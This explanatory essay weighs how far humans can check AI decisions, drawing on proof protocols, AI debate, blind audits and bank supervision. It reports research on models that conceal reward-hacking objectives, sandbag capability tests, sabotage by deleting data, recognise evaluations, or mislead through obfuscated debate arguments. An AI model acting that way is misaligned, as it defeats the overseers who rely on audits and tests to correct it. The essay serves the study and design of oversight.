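If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and the prover can always tell which. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B. No amount of computing power can recover the coin toss, so a bluffing prover has to guess and will be right half the time. The probability of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. After 20 correct answers, the checker is almost certain that the graphs differ without having compared them.

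The protocol needs a precise claim because the checker must know for certain whether each answer is right. The checker has to keep the coin toss private, since a prover who saw the result could answer correctly every time. The checker also has to repeat the question with fresh tosses, because a prover who is only guessing has a 50% chance of being right in a single round. The checker looks only at whether the answer is A or B, so the prover's eloquence doesn't affect the result.

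In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, followed by Adi Shamir, showed that a checker with little time can verify the answers to very hard problems by questioning a single untrusted prover. This works for any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. One example is working out which player can force a win from a given position in a board game with a limited number of moves. The result, known as IP = PSPACE, also shows that the checker can't use this method for problems that require more memory.

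The method turns the prover's claim into equations between polynomials and tests them at random values. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at ten points at most. If the checker picks one of a million values at random, a false equation therefore has at most a ten in a million chance of passing.

László Babai, Fortnow and Lund then showed that two provers are even more useful if the checker keeps them apart. Their result, MIP = NEXP, means that the checker can verify claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. A single prover could adapt each answer to the questions so far. Two provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither can see what the checker asks the other. The checker might ask one about several entries in a proof, and the other about just one of those entries. The second prover doesn't know which other entries the first was asked about, so the only safe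 policy for both is to answer from one fixed, consistent proof.

In principle, an organisation could use two copies of the same AI model as the provers, since the theorem allows the provers to agree on everything in advance. It would have to prevent the copies from exchanging messages once the questions began.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

Few decisions take the form of equations. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser kind of check, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human decides which made the better case. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

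Suppose one system claims that a city's 10,000 benefit payments last month came to €6.2 million, and the true total is lower. The other system asks for a subtotal for each half of the list. The subtotals have to add up to €6.2 million, so at least one is wrong, and the other system points to it. They split that half again and repeat. After at most 14 rounds they reach a single payment, and the judge only has to look up that one. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any PSPACE question through debate. In a small experiment, they used a program as the judge and had it identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

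The payments example works because the honest system can calculate every subtotal. In a 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when it can't. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, with an error somewhere that neither side knows how to find. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to name the bad step, so the judge sees a long argument with no visible flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

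Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have worked on the problem in theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs a manageable amount of computing even if its opponent has vastly more, and the judge inspects only a few steps. The protocols require a task that somebody could in principle write out as steps for humans to judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one system breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second system has to give estimates that its opponent can't show to be biased, instead of having to find the error. The guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates, and many long arguments may fail that condition.

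Experiments on debate between language models have had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories that only the debating models could read. People who judged debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had no help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with judges answering alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and the results on other tasks were mixed. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes, which a liaison usually can't do in a real case.

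Debate also depends on a judge who can resist a persuasive speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed others' minds about British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still did worse than the AI. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

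The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A liaison could impose a similar limit on the system's explanations. But the coached debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, so a short answer can still mislead.

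Nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so they don't show how a debate between two AI systems would end. They are closer to a liaison discussing a doubtful case with the system that decided it. The people in the study were also giving opinions on policy, so they had no payslip or page of a file to check.

### Does checking mean redoing the work?

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, doubt that a human can usefully check open-ended analysis by an AI at all. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, they contrast language models with older systems that give an officer a risk score. The officer can add facts that the older system didn't have and decide whether the score makes sense. A language model that summarises the intelligence on a suspect does the officer's own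 analysis. To find an error in it, the officer has to know the right analysis already, in which case the system wasn't needed, or work it out, which takes the time that the system was supposed to save.

The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a model condenses a 300-page case file into two pages. The officer can check each sentence against the page it cites, which is quicker than writing the summary. But the officer has to read the whole file to find out whether the model left out something important.

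But it goes too far as a general rule. The zeta result is a counterexample, because a computer can check the proof without redoing the search that produced it. Redoing a random sample of the work is also enough to estimate the error rate. And if a second AI system read the case file and found that the summary ignores a witness on page 212, the officer would have one page to read instead of 300.

Debate can make sure that the judge hears about page 212, but nobody has a formal definition of how much weight it deserves. Relins and Birks point out that a summary can mislead by giving some evidence too much weight, even if every sentence in it is true. Two experienced officers could read all 300 pages and still disagree about how much the witness matters.

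Automatic checks have limits even where they are easiest to build. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. The tests covered only what the programmers had thought to specify. Similarly, a Lean statement may not match the theorem in the paper.

### Which decisions resemble proofs

A decision resembles a proof if people agreed beforehand on an exact standard for it and an outsider can apply that standard with much less effort than the decision took. In many decisions, only some parts meet these conditions.

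| Decision | What a liaison can check quickly | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly rota for 200 nurses | Whether every shift has cover and everyone gets the required rest | Whether the rota is fair |
| Refusing housing benefit because of income | Whether the income is over the limit and the sums are right | Whether the income figure is true and includes only what the rules count |
| A change to a computer program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
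| A summary of a police case file | Whether the quotations and page references are accurate | What is missing, and how much weight each piece of evidence deserves |
| Dismissing a driver for fraud | Whether the logged trips match the alert | Whether the driver meant to cheat |

The rota is the closest to a proof. Finding a rota that satisfies all the rules can be very hard, but a simple program can confirm in seconds that a given one does. A program can check the central part of the benefit decision in a similar way, and the city could write its rules in a formal language. A computer could then prove that a claimant with an income of €1,620 is over the limit, but not that her income is €1,620. A claim about a model's aims, such as that it has no hidden objective, is further from a proof than anything in the table, because nobody can yet state it precisely enough for a program to check.

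Organisations may be tempted to replace a hard question with one that a machine can settle. Cigna's PxDx software, for example, matched codes to decide whether a test was medically necessary. An outside liaison who confirmed that every code had been matched correctly would still not have known whether the tests were necessary. Similarly, a proof of the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture can pass Lean's check without proving the conjecture itself.

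## A blind test of auditors looking for a hidden objective

No program can yet check that a model has no hidden objective, but researchers can plant one and see whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave the model to several teams who had to work out what was wrong without being told the objective.

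The hidden objective came from the way developers train chatbots. A second program, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Reward models have flaws, so an answer can score well without being much use to the person who asked. Marks and his colleagues taught their model to exploit known flaws. Its answers could look helpful even though it was pursuing the score, so the auditors had to find out whether the apparent reasons for its answers were the real ones.

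*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that several teams identified both the aim and the particular flaws. These teams relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without access to the data failed. A likely reason is that someone who sees only a model's answers may notice odd habits, each of which could have many causes. The training data shows what the developers taught the model, which can connect the habits to a single aim.

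The result shows that people can uncover a concealed aim if they have the right evidence, but not how often they would. The researchers had planted this aim, so there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model may be looking for something that isn't there, and has to decide when to stop. The test also involved only one model, which did have a hidden aim, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported one in a model that had none. And that model, from early 2025, was far less capable than the models that auditors faced in 2026.

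### AI systems as auditors

People can take a test like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could attempt it many times from the same starting point. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixed on an early guess and neglected other explanations. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

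Tools for searching the training data and interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity, helped most. In one example, an agent guessed from this activity that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same test it used to measure the agent's performance, so the success rates may be too high.

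Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with models containing planted quirks and found seven of the ten. A person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country, and didn't disclose it when asked. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used another AI model to write a large and varied batch of prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%.

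Interpretability tools did worse than the best prompting tools. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored or couldn't distinguish from noise. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have used the same evidence better. But the result suggests that an organisation can't improve an audit just by granting more access.

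Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since nine could be false alarms of the kind that made the housing liaison lose credibility. AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor reports a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have one.

### Open sabotage and concealed ability

Two later blind tests did include innocent models, and their results were very different.

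*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they perform worse on a test than they could. Companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could be released with too few. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to work out which ones. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that did not sandbag.

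The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, and this time they could also train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Training was more useful as a remedy for sandbagging than as a test for it. A single correct example was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance, but some of the other models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

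The auditors did much better in the other test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two innocent versions. A researcher working with an AI auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. He was more than 97% sure that each saboteur was trying to do harm, and put the chance that each innocent model was a saboteur below 50%.

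The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and usually flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on each one. But all five models also misbehaved in lesser ways, and the worst examples disappeared when the agent combined its notes into averages and an overall report. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, whereas a housing liaison who signs off a summary relies on the summary instead of reading the individual cases.

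Two hours were enough to catch the saboteurs, which made no attempt to hide, but 240 person-hours were not enough for the models that Taylor's team had designed to defeat the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that Anthropic's audit would catch a model that sabotaged the company openly. Their auditor was an insider who does the same job before real releases, so an outside liaison might have taken longer. Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round. They add that models trained to fool auditors may be harder to detect than ones that go wrong by accident.

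### What each kind of access can show

Companies give outside testers varying amounts of access, usually by contract. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels for describing it:

- **Access Level 1 (AL1)** lets testers question the model and read its answers and written reasoning. They can use versions without the usual safety training, but receive only basic information about how the company made the model.
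- **Access Level 2 (AL2)** adds the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word, the ability to train it further, and a detailed description of the company's own test methods.
- **Access Level 3 (AL3)** adds the model's internal workings, a detailed breakdown of its training data, and the company's full test reports.

Charnock and colleagues wrote these levels for tests of dangerous abilities, but they also help show what a liaison could establish about an AI system that makes decisions.

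| Access | Level | What a liaison could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | AL1 | Whether a decision is right, given independent facts about the case; whether errors are rare, given enough representative cases |
| Written reasoning | AL1 | Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones, mainly when the reasoning contradicts them |
| Word probabilities and further training | AL2 | How likely rare errors are; whether the model has abilities that it didn't show |
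| Weights and internal activity | AL3 | Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones; whether the model treats a situation as a test |
| Training data | Outline at AL1, detail at AL3 | Whether the model has learned an aim that its answers don't reveal |
| Company documents | Brief assurances at AL1, full reports at AL3 | Whether the record is true, if somebody else holds a matching record |

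At AL1, a company can assure the testers that its internal results don't contradict theirs. OpenAI gave such an assurance to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A tester who repeats the assurance is vouching for company results that they can't verify without the full reports. None of the three levels lists logs of real use, which a liaison would need to compare how a system behaves in everyday use with how it behaves in tests.

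Training data was decisive in Marks's test, but Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have given outsiders more than the AL1 outline of its training data. They also found no case in which outside testers had full access to the internal workings of a model that its developer keeps private. On this evidence, outside testers were in much the same position as the team that failed in Marks's test.

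Companies have reasons to limit what they share with testers. Competitors could copy a leaked recipe for training data, and attackers could use a leaked list of weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting testers work on company premises or through a controlled interface, so the model never leaves the company's servers. They consider AL2 clearly achievable already.

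### Models that recognise a test

More access doesn't help much if the model behaves differently whenever somebody tests it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title term for a model's ability to detect that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. Either way, the result is poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

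In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations. They showed each model transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which kind each one was. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 80% of the time. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

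The exact ranking is less reliable. Every model judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, so the choice of transcripts can change which model seems most aware. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly. Their results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often a model considers the possibility without being asked, or acts on it.

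Anthropic has tried to measure that too, using interpretability tools to look for signs that a model treated an audit as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Mythos 5.2's system card, the report published with the model, as quoted in cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In it, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to think better or worse of the model's audit results.

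Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI found that, as training to improve their abilities continued, o3 and its later models reasoned more about features of their situation, such as being tested. OpenAI says that test awareness has already affected the results of some evaluations. Li and colleagues cite several supporting studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed.

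One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor instructions, tools and code from everyday use to see whether its audits would pass as real work. The success rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated about as often as before. Recognising a test may make little difference to this kind of cheating, but the experiment can't settle the question because most of the audits were still recognisable.

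Specialists differ on how much evidence remains. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, agrees that test results are hard to apply outside the test. But he also sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. This claim is narrower than a general assurance of good behaviour, and it is compatible with Selsam's warning.

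### How far to trust written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal things that the answer doesn't. In one of Treutlein's transcripts, a saboteur refused an unauthorised request, but its reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, because a model can act on something it never writes down. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models without written reasoning mentioned being in a test less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, describes a Mythos model that acted as though it had recognised a test but showed no sign of this in its reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore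 treat written mentions of a test as a lower bound on how often models recognise one.

The rate of mentions can also change a lot during a model's training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80%. Some of that rise could reflect a greater tendency to write the thought down, so a low rate in another model is weak evidence that it rarely has the thought.

In the housing case, if the claimant's postcode appeared in the reasoning, the liaison would have good reason to doubt that income alone decided the claim. The postcode could still have affected the decision if only income appeared, so the liaison would still need to rerun the case.

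### Days allowed before a release

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Recent tests have usually been much shorter. The table's figures up to GPT-5.5 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them from system cards and testers' reports with help from an AI model and spot-checked the results. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from NPR.

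| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
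| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

None of the test periods in the table reached 20 business days. The table doesn't prove that test periods are shrinking, because the testers differ and many companies don't disclose the dates. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

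Taylor's auditors had 160 person-hours in their first round, or about one working week for a team of four. Several of the real testers had a similar amount of time, although they were mostly measuring abilities rather than searching for a model that hid them. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with less than about three weeks can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

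Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this limit with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version 12 days before the release and a second two days later. Apollo saw signs of test awareness during its review, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time, and decided against a formal assessment. The public learned less about the model than it would have from a full assessment, but Apollo avoided endorsing a conclusion it couldn't support.

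Charnock and colleagues point out a drawback of longer tests. A company may keep changing its model during the 20 business days, so the version testers examine may differ considerably from the one the public gets.

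## Resident examiners at JPMorgan

An outside tester with four days before a release can't learn much about how a company works. One remedy is to station outsiders inside the company permanently. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that when Anthropic admitted six evaluators from METR in October 2026, it compared them with the government examiners who work inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have worked this way for decades, and official inquiries have described two of their failures in detail.

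### Who the examiners are and what they can order

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. Both agencies keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners are government employees, and the OCC pays its own from compulsory fees that it sets, so a bank can't stop paying an examiner it dislikes. But a bank can switch regulators by changing its charter, which gives the agencies some reason not to be much stricter than one another.

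Federal law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison. A bank can show examiners confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. In return, the examiners keep what they learn secret, and the bank may not publish their findings.

Examiners work through the bank's management and don't give orders to traders. They usually begin with a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention", about a problem that management has to fix. They also rate the bank, and a poor rating can prevent it from expanding. If this doesn't work, the agency can negotiate a private agreement with the bank, issue a formal order, impose fines or remove executives. The stronger measures need approval from senior officials and lawyers at headquarters, so an examiner's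 authority depends partly on their willingness to approve them.

The OCC moves the lead examiner at a large bank to another post after about five years to keep them from becoming too attached to the bank. Federal law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a paid job at a bank they recently examined.

### Losses at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, ran the portfolio from London. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the portfolio's net size tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Other traders called the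 man behind the largest positions the London Whale. The losses exposed a serious failure of control but didn't threaten the bank's survival, since JPMorgan still made a record profit that year.

The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. According to *Bank Regulators Under Scrutiny in JPMorgan Loss* (*New York Times*, 2012), the New York Fed had roughly 40 more, but neither agency had stationed anyone at the Chief Investment Office's premises in London or New York.

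Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, drawing on the Senate's findings, recounts that JPMorgan managers pressed traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months. The traders had normally valued derivatives at the middle of the range of prices quoted by dealers, but in early 2012 they began to pick prices nearer the favourable end. An examiner who read the resulting figures would have seen a smaller loss and no sign that the method had changed.

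The bank also left the office's results out of reports that the OCC normally received. In late January it told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then enlarged it. Earlier, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had briefly stopped the investment bank's daily profit reports to the OCC because he thought the agency was getting too much information.

An examiner who keeps a list of expected reports can notice when one is missing. The OCC did not ask for the missing information until April, after newspapers had written about the trades.

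### What the OCC had already received

Other warnings did reach the examiners. From January to April 2012, the Chief Investment Office broke its risk limits and warning thresholds more than 330 times. According to Mother Jones, the bank sent the OCC reports showing hundreds of breaches, but officials told the Senate hearing that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. They had used risk-based selection, as the liaison in the housing example could, but had misjudged where the risk was.

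JPMorgan had also changed how it measured the risk. One of its main measures was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. In January the derivatives pushed the whole bank over its limit on this measure for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then introduced a new model that cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not made the portfolio any safer.

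JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that employees ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. An examiner who repeated the calculation might have found the error, but asking why the reported risk had halved while the portfolio was growing would have been enough. The OCC knew about the new model but did not challenge it. When Senator Carl Levin asked an OCC official at the 2013 hearing whether the change should have been a red flag, the official agreed that it should have.

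In 2010 OCC examiners reviewed the Chief Investment Office and told it to document its investment decisions better. The office's head, Ina Drew, complained at length to the lead examiner about the OCC's interference. The OCC did not properly check whether the bank had made the improvement. When examiners finally asked about the trades in April 2012, they at first accepted the bank's explanation that the portfolio was a hedge, meaning it reduced the bank's risk.

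Better access would have helped with the false valuations, which nobody could have spotted from the summary figures. It would have made little difference to the limit breaches, because the OCC already had reports of them and its examiners had the legal power to demand an explanation for each one. There were too many breaches for a person to investigate each in depth, but a monthly count would have shown that something had gone wrong.

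In 2013 American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million over the affair, but by then the examiners could not recover the money the bank had lost.

### Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco knew much more about the weaknesses of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The bank served technology companies, and as they raised money its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. They asked for another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

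The Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks later. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. In 2021 supervisors had told it to improve its planning for a shortage of cash, but still rated it satisfactory in that area. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk during three successive annual examinations, but didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022.

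In August 2022 the supervisors downgraded SVB's management and began to prepare an agreement that would require the bank to fix its problems. They had the legal authority to act throughout, but they still hadn't finished the agreement when the bank failed seven months later. The review partly blames the delay on a change in supervisory policy, after which staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

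SVB, like JPMorgan, had altered a risk model to make its risk look smaller. When its calculations showed that it had broken an internal limit on interest-rate risk in 2022, it assumed that customers would keep their deposits there for longer. That brought the figure back within the limit without reducing the risk.

Earlier enforcement might not have saved SVB. Interest rates had already risen a good deal by August 2022, so the bank would have had to sell many of its bonds at a loss to reduce the danger. Supervisors would probably have needed to force changes in 2021, when the evidence was weaker and the bank looked profitable. The review was the Fed's assessment of its own work, but the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in a separate preliminary review published the same day. It found that regulators had identified the problems but had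 not escalated them in time.

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay with a 1991 law that requires regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. SVB did not trigger the rule before its final days because accounting standards let it leave losses on bonds out of its capital if it intended to hold them until they matured. Those losses were about $15 billion at the end of 2022, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity. An automatic trigger can make up for a hesitant supervisor only if it is tied to a measure that captures the problem.

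### How examiners come to see things the bank's way

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Capture can take the crude form of bribery, but the more common worry about resident examiners is that they gradually adopt a bank's view of what is normal because they spend every day there.

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. His confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* drew on interviews with New York Fed staff, many of whom described too much deference to banks. Examiners relied on bank employees for information and feared that they would get it more slowly after a confrontation. Inside the New York Fed, people avoided raising problems without a consensus, and findings weakened as they passed through layers of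 managers. One employee told Beim they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

This is good evidence that staff recognised the problem, though people who volunteer criticism after a crisis may remember the worst cases best. Recordings made by Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, are more direct evidence. *Inside the New York Fed* (Jake Bernstein, ProPublica, 2014) describes one in which the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called a transaction "legal but shady". His team then discussed how to raise it with the bank, and asked its questions so gently that Goldman had little to answer. The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She said it was for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

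The legal scholar James Kwak offers an explanation that doesn't assume dishonesty. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, people of higher status, and people they know. A resident examiner may work with all three kinds every day. Rotating examiners between banks helps with personal relationships but much less with status, since the next bank also has well-paid experts who know its products better than the examiner does.

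The prospect of a future job at a bank is another suspected cause, but the evidence is less clear. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, followed the careers of bank regulators and found that more of them moved to private employers during periods of strict enforcement. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency, we would expect the opposite. Banks may instead want people who understand complicated rules, and need them most when enforcement is strict. These career patterns don't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

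### Whether examiners make banks safer

William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, told senators in 2014 that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on patrol. An examiner's successes in that role are hard to see, because when an examiner persuades a bank to drop a dangerous trade, both keep quiet about it and no inquiry follows. The London Whale and SVB cases are therefore a biased sample of examiners' work, much as Petrov's decision is a biased sample of decisions by officers who distrusted an alarm.

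But any supervisor, however ineffective, could use the argument as an excuse, so economists have looked for situations in which similar banks received different amounts of supervision. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) found one in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even when banks of the same size in other districts don't. These banks held safer loans and had steadier results than similar banks with less attention, without growing more slowly or making less profit. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, so they had an institutional interest in the result, but their method doesn't depend on supervisors' opinions of their own work.

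In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after the OCC closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, relied more on borrowing and became more likely to fail. On balance, these banks seem to have behaved better when their examiners were nearby. If closeness mainly led to capture, the closures should have made supervision stricter instead.

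John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a more drastic loss of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983 the regulator of savings institutions in several southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not follow, and examinations became much less frequent. The institutions supervised by that office took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

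Examiners' ratings also depend on whom they work for. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal examiners who took turns at the same banks on a schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The banks had not changed their business every time the examiners changed, so most of the difference must come from the regulators.

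None of these studies isolates the effect of stationing examiners at one very large bank year-round. Most cover smaller banks with periodic examinations, where capture may be less of a problem. Still, they support stationing people close to what they check, and they give some reason to have two teams that answer to different authorities alternate in examining the same institution.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

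An AI company, like a bank, knows much more about its risks than any visitor does, and some of its most dangerous activity happens before customers see the product. A resident examiner can compare what managers promised in January with what they did in March. But residents can also come to depend on helpful colleagues, and a six-person team at a company whose mission it admires may be especially open to the kind of influence Kwak describes.

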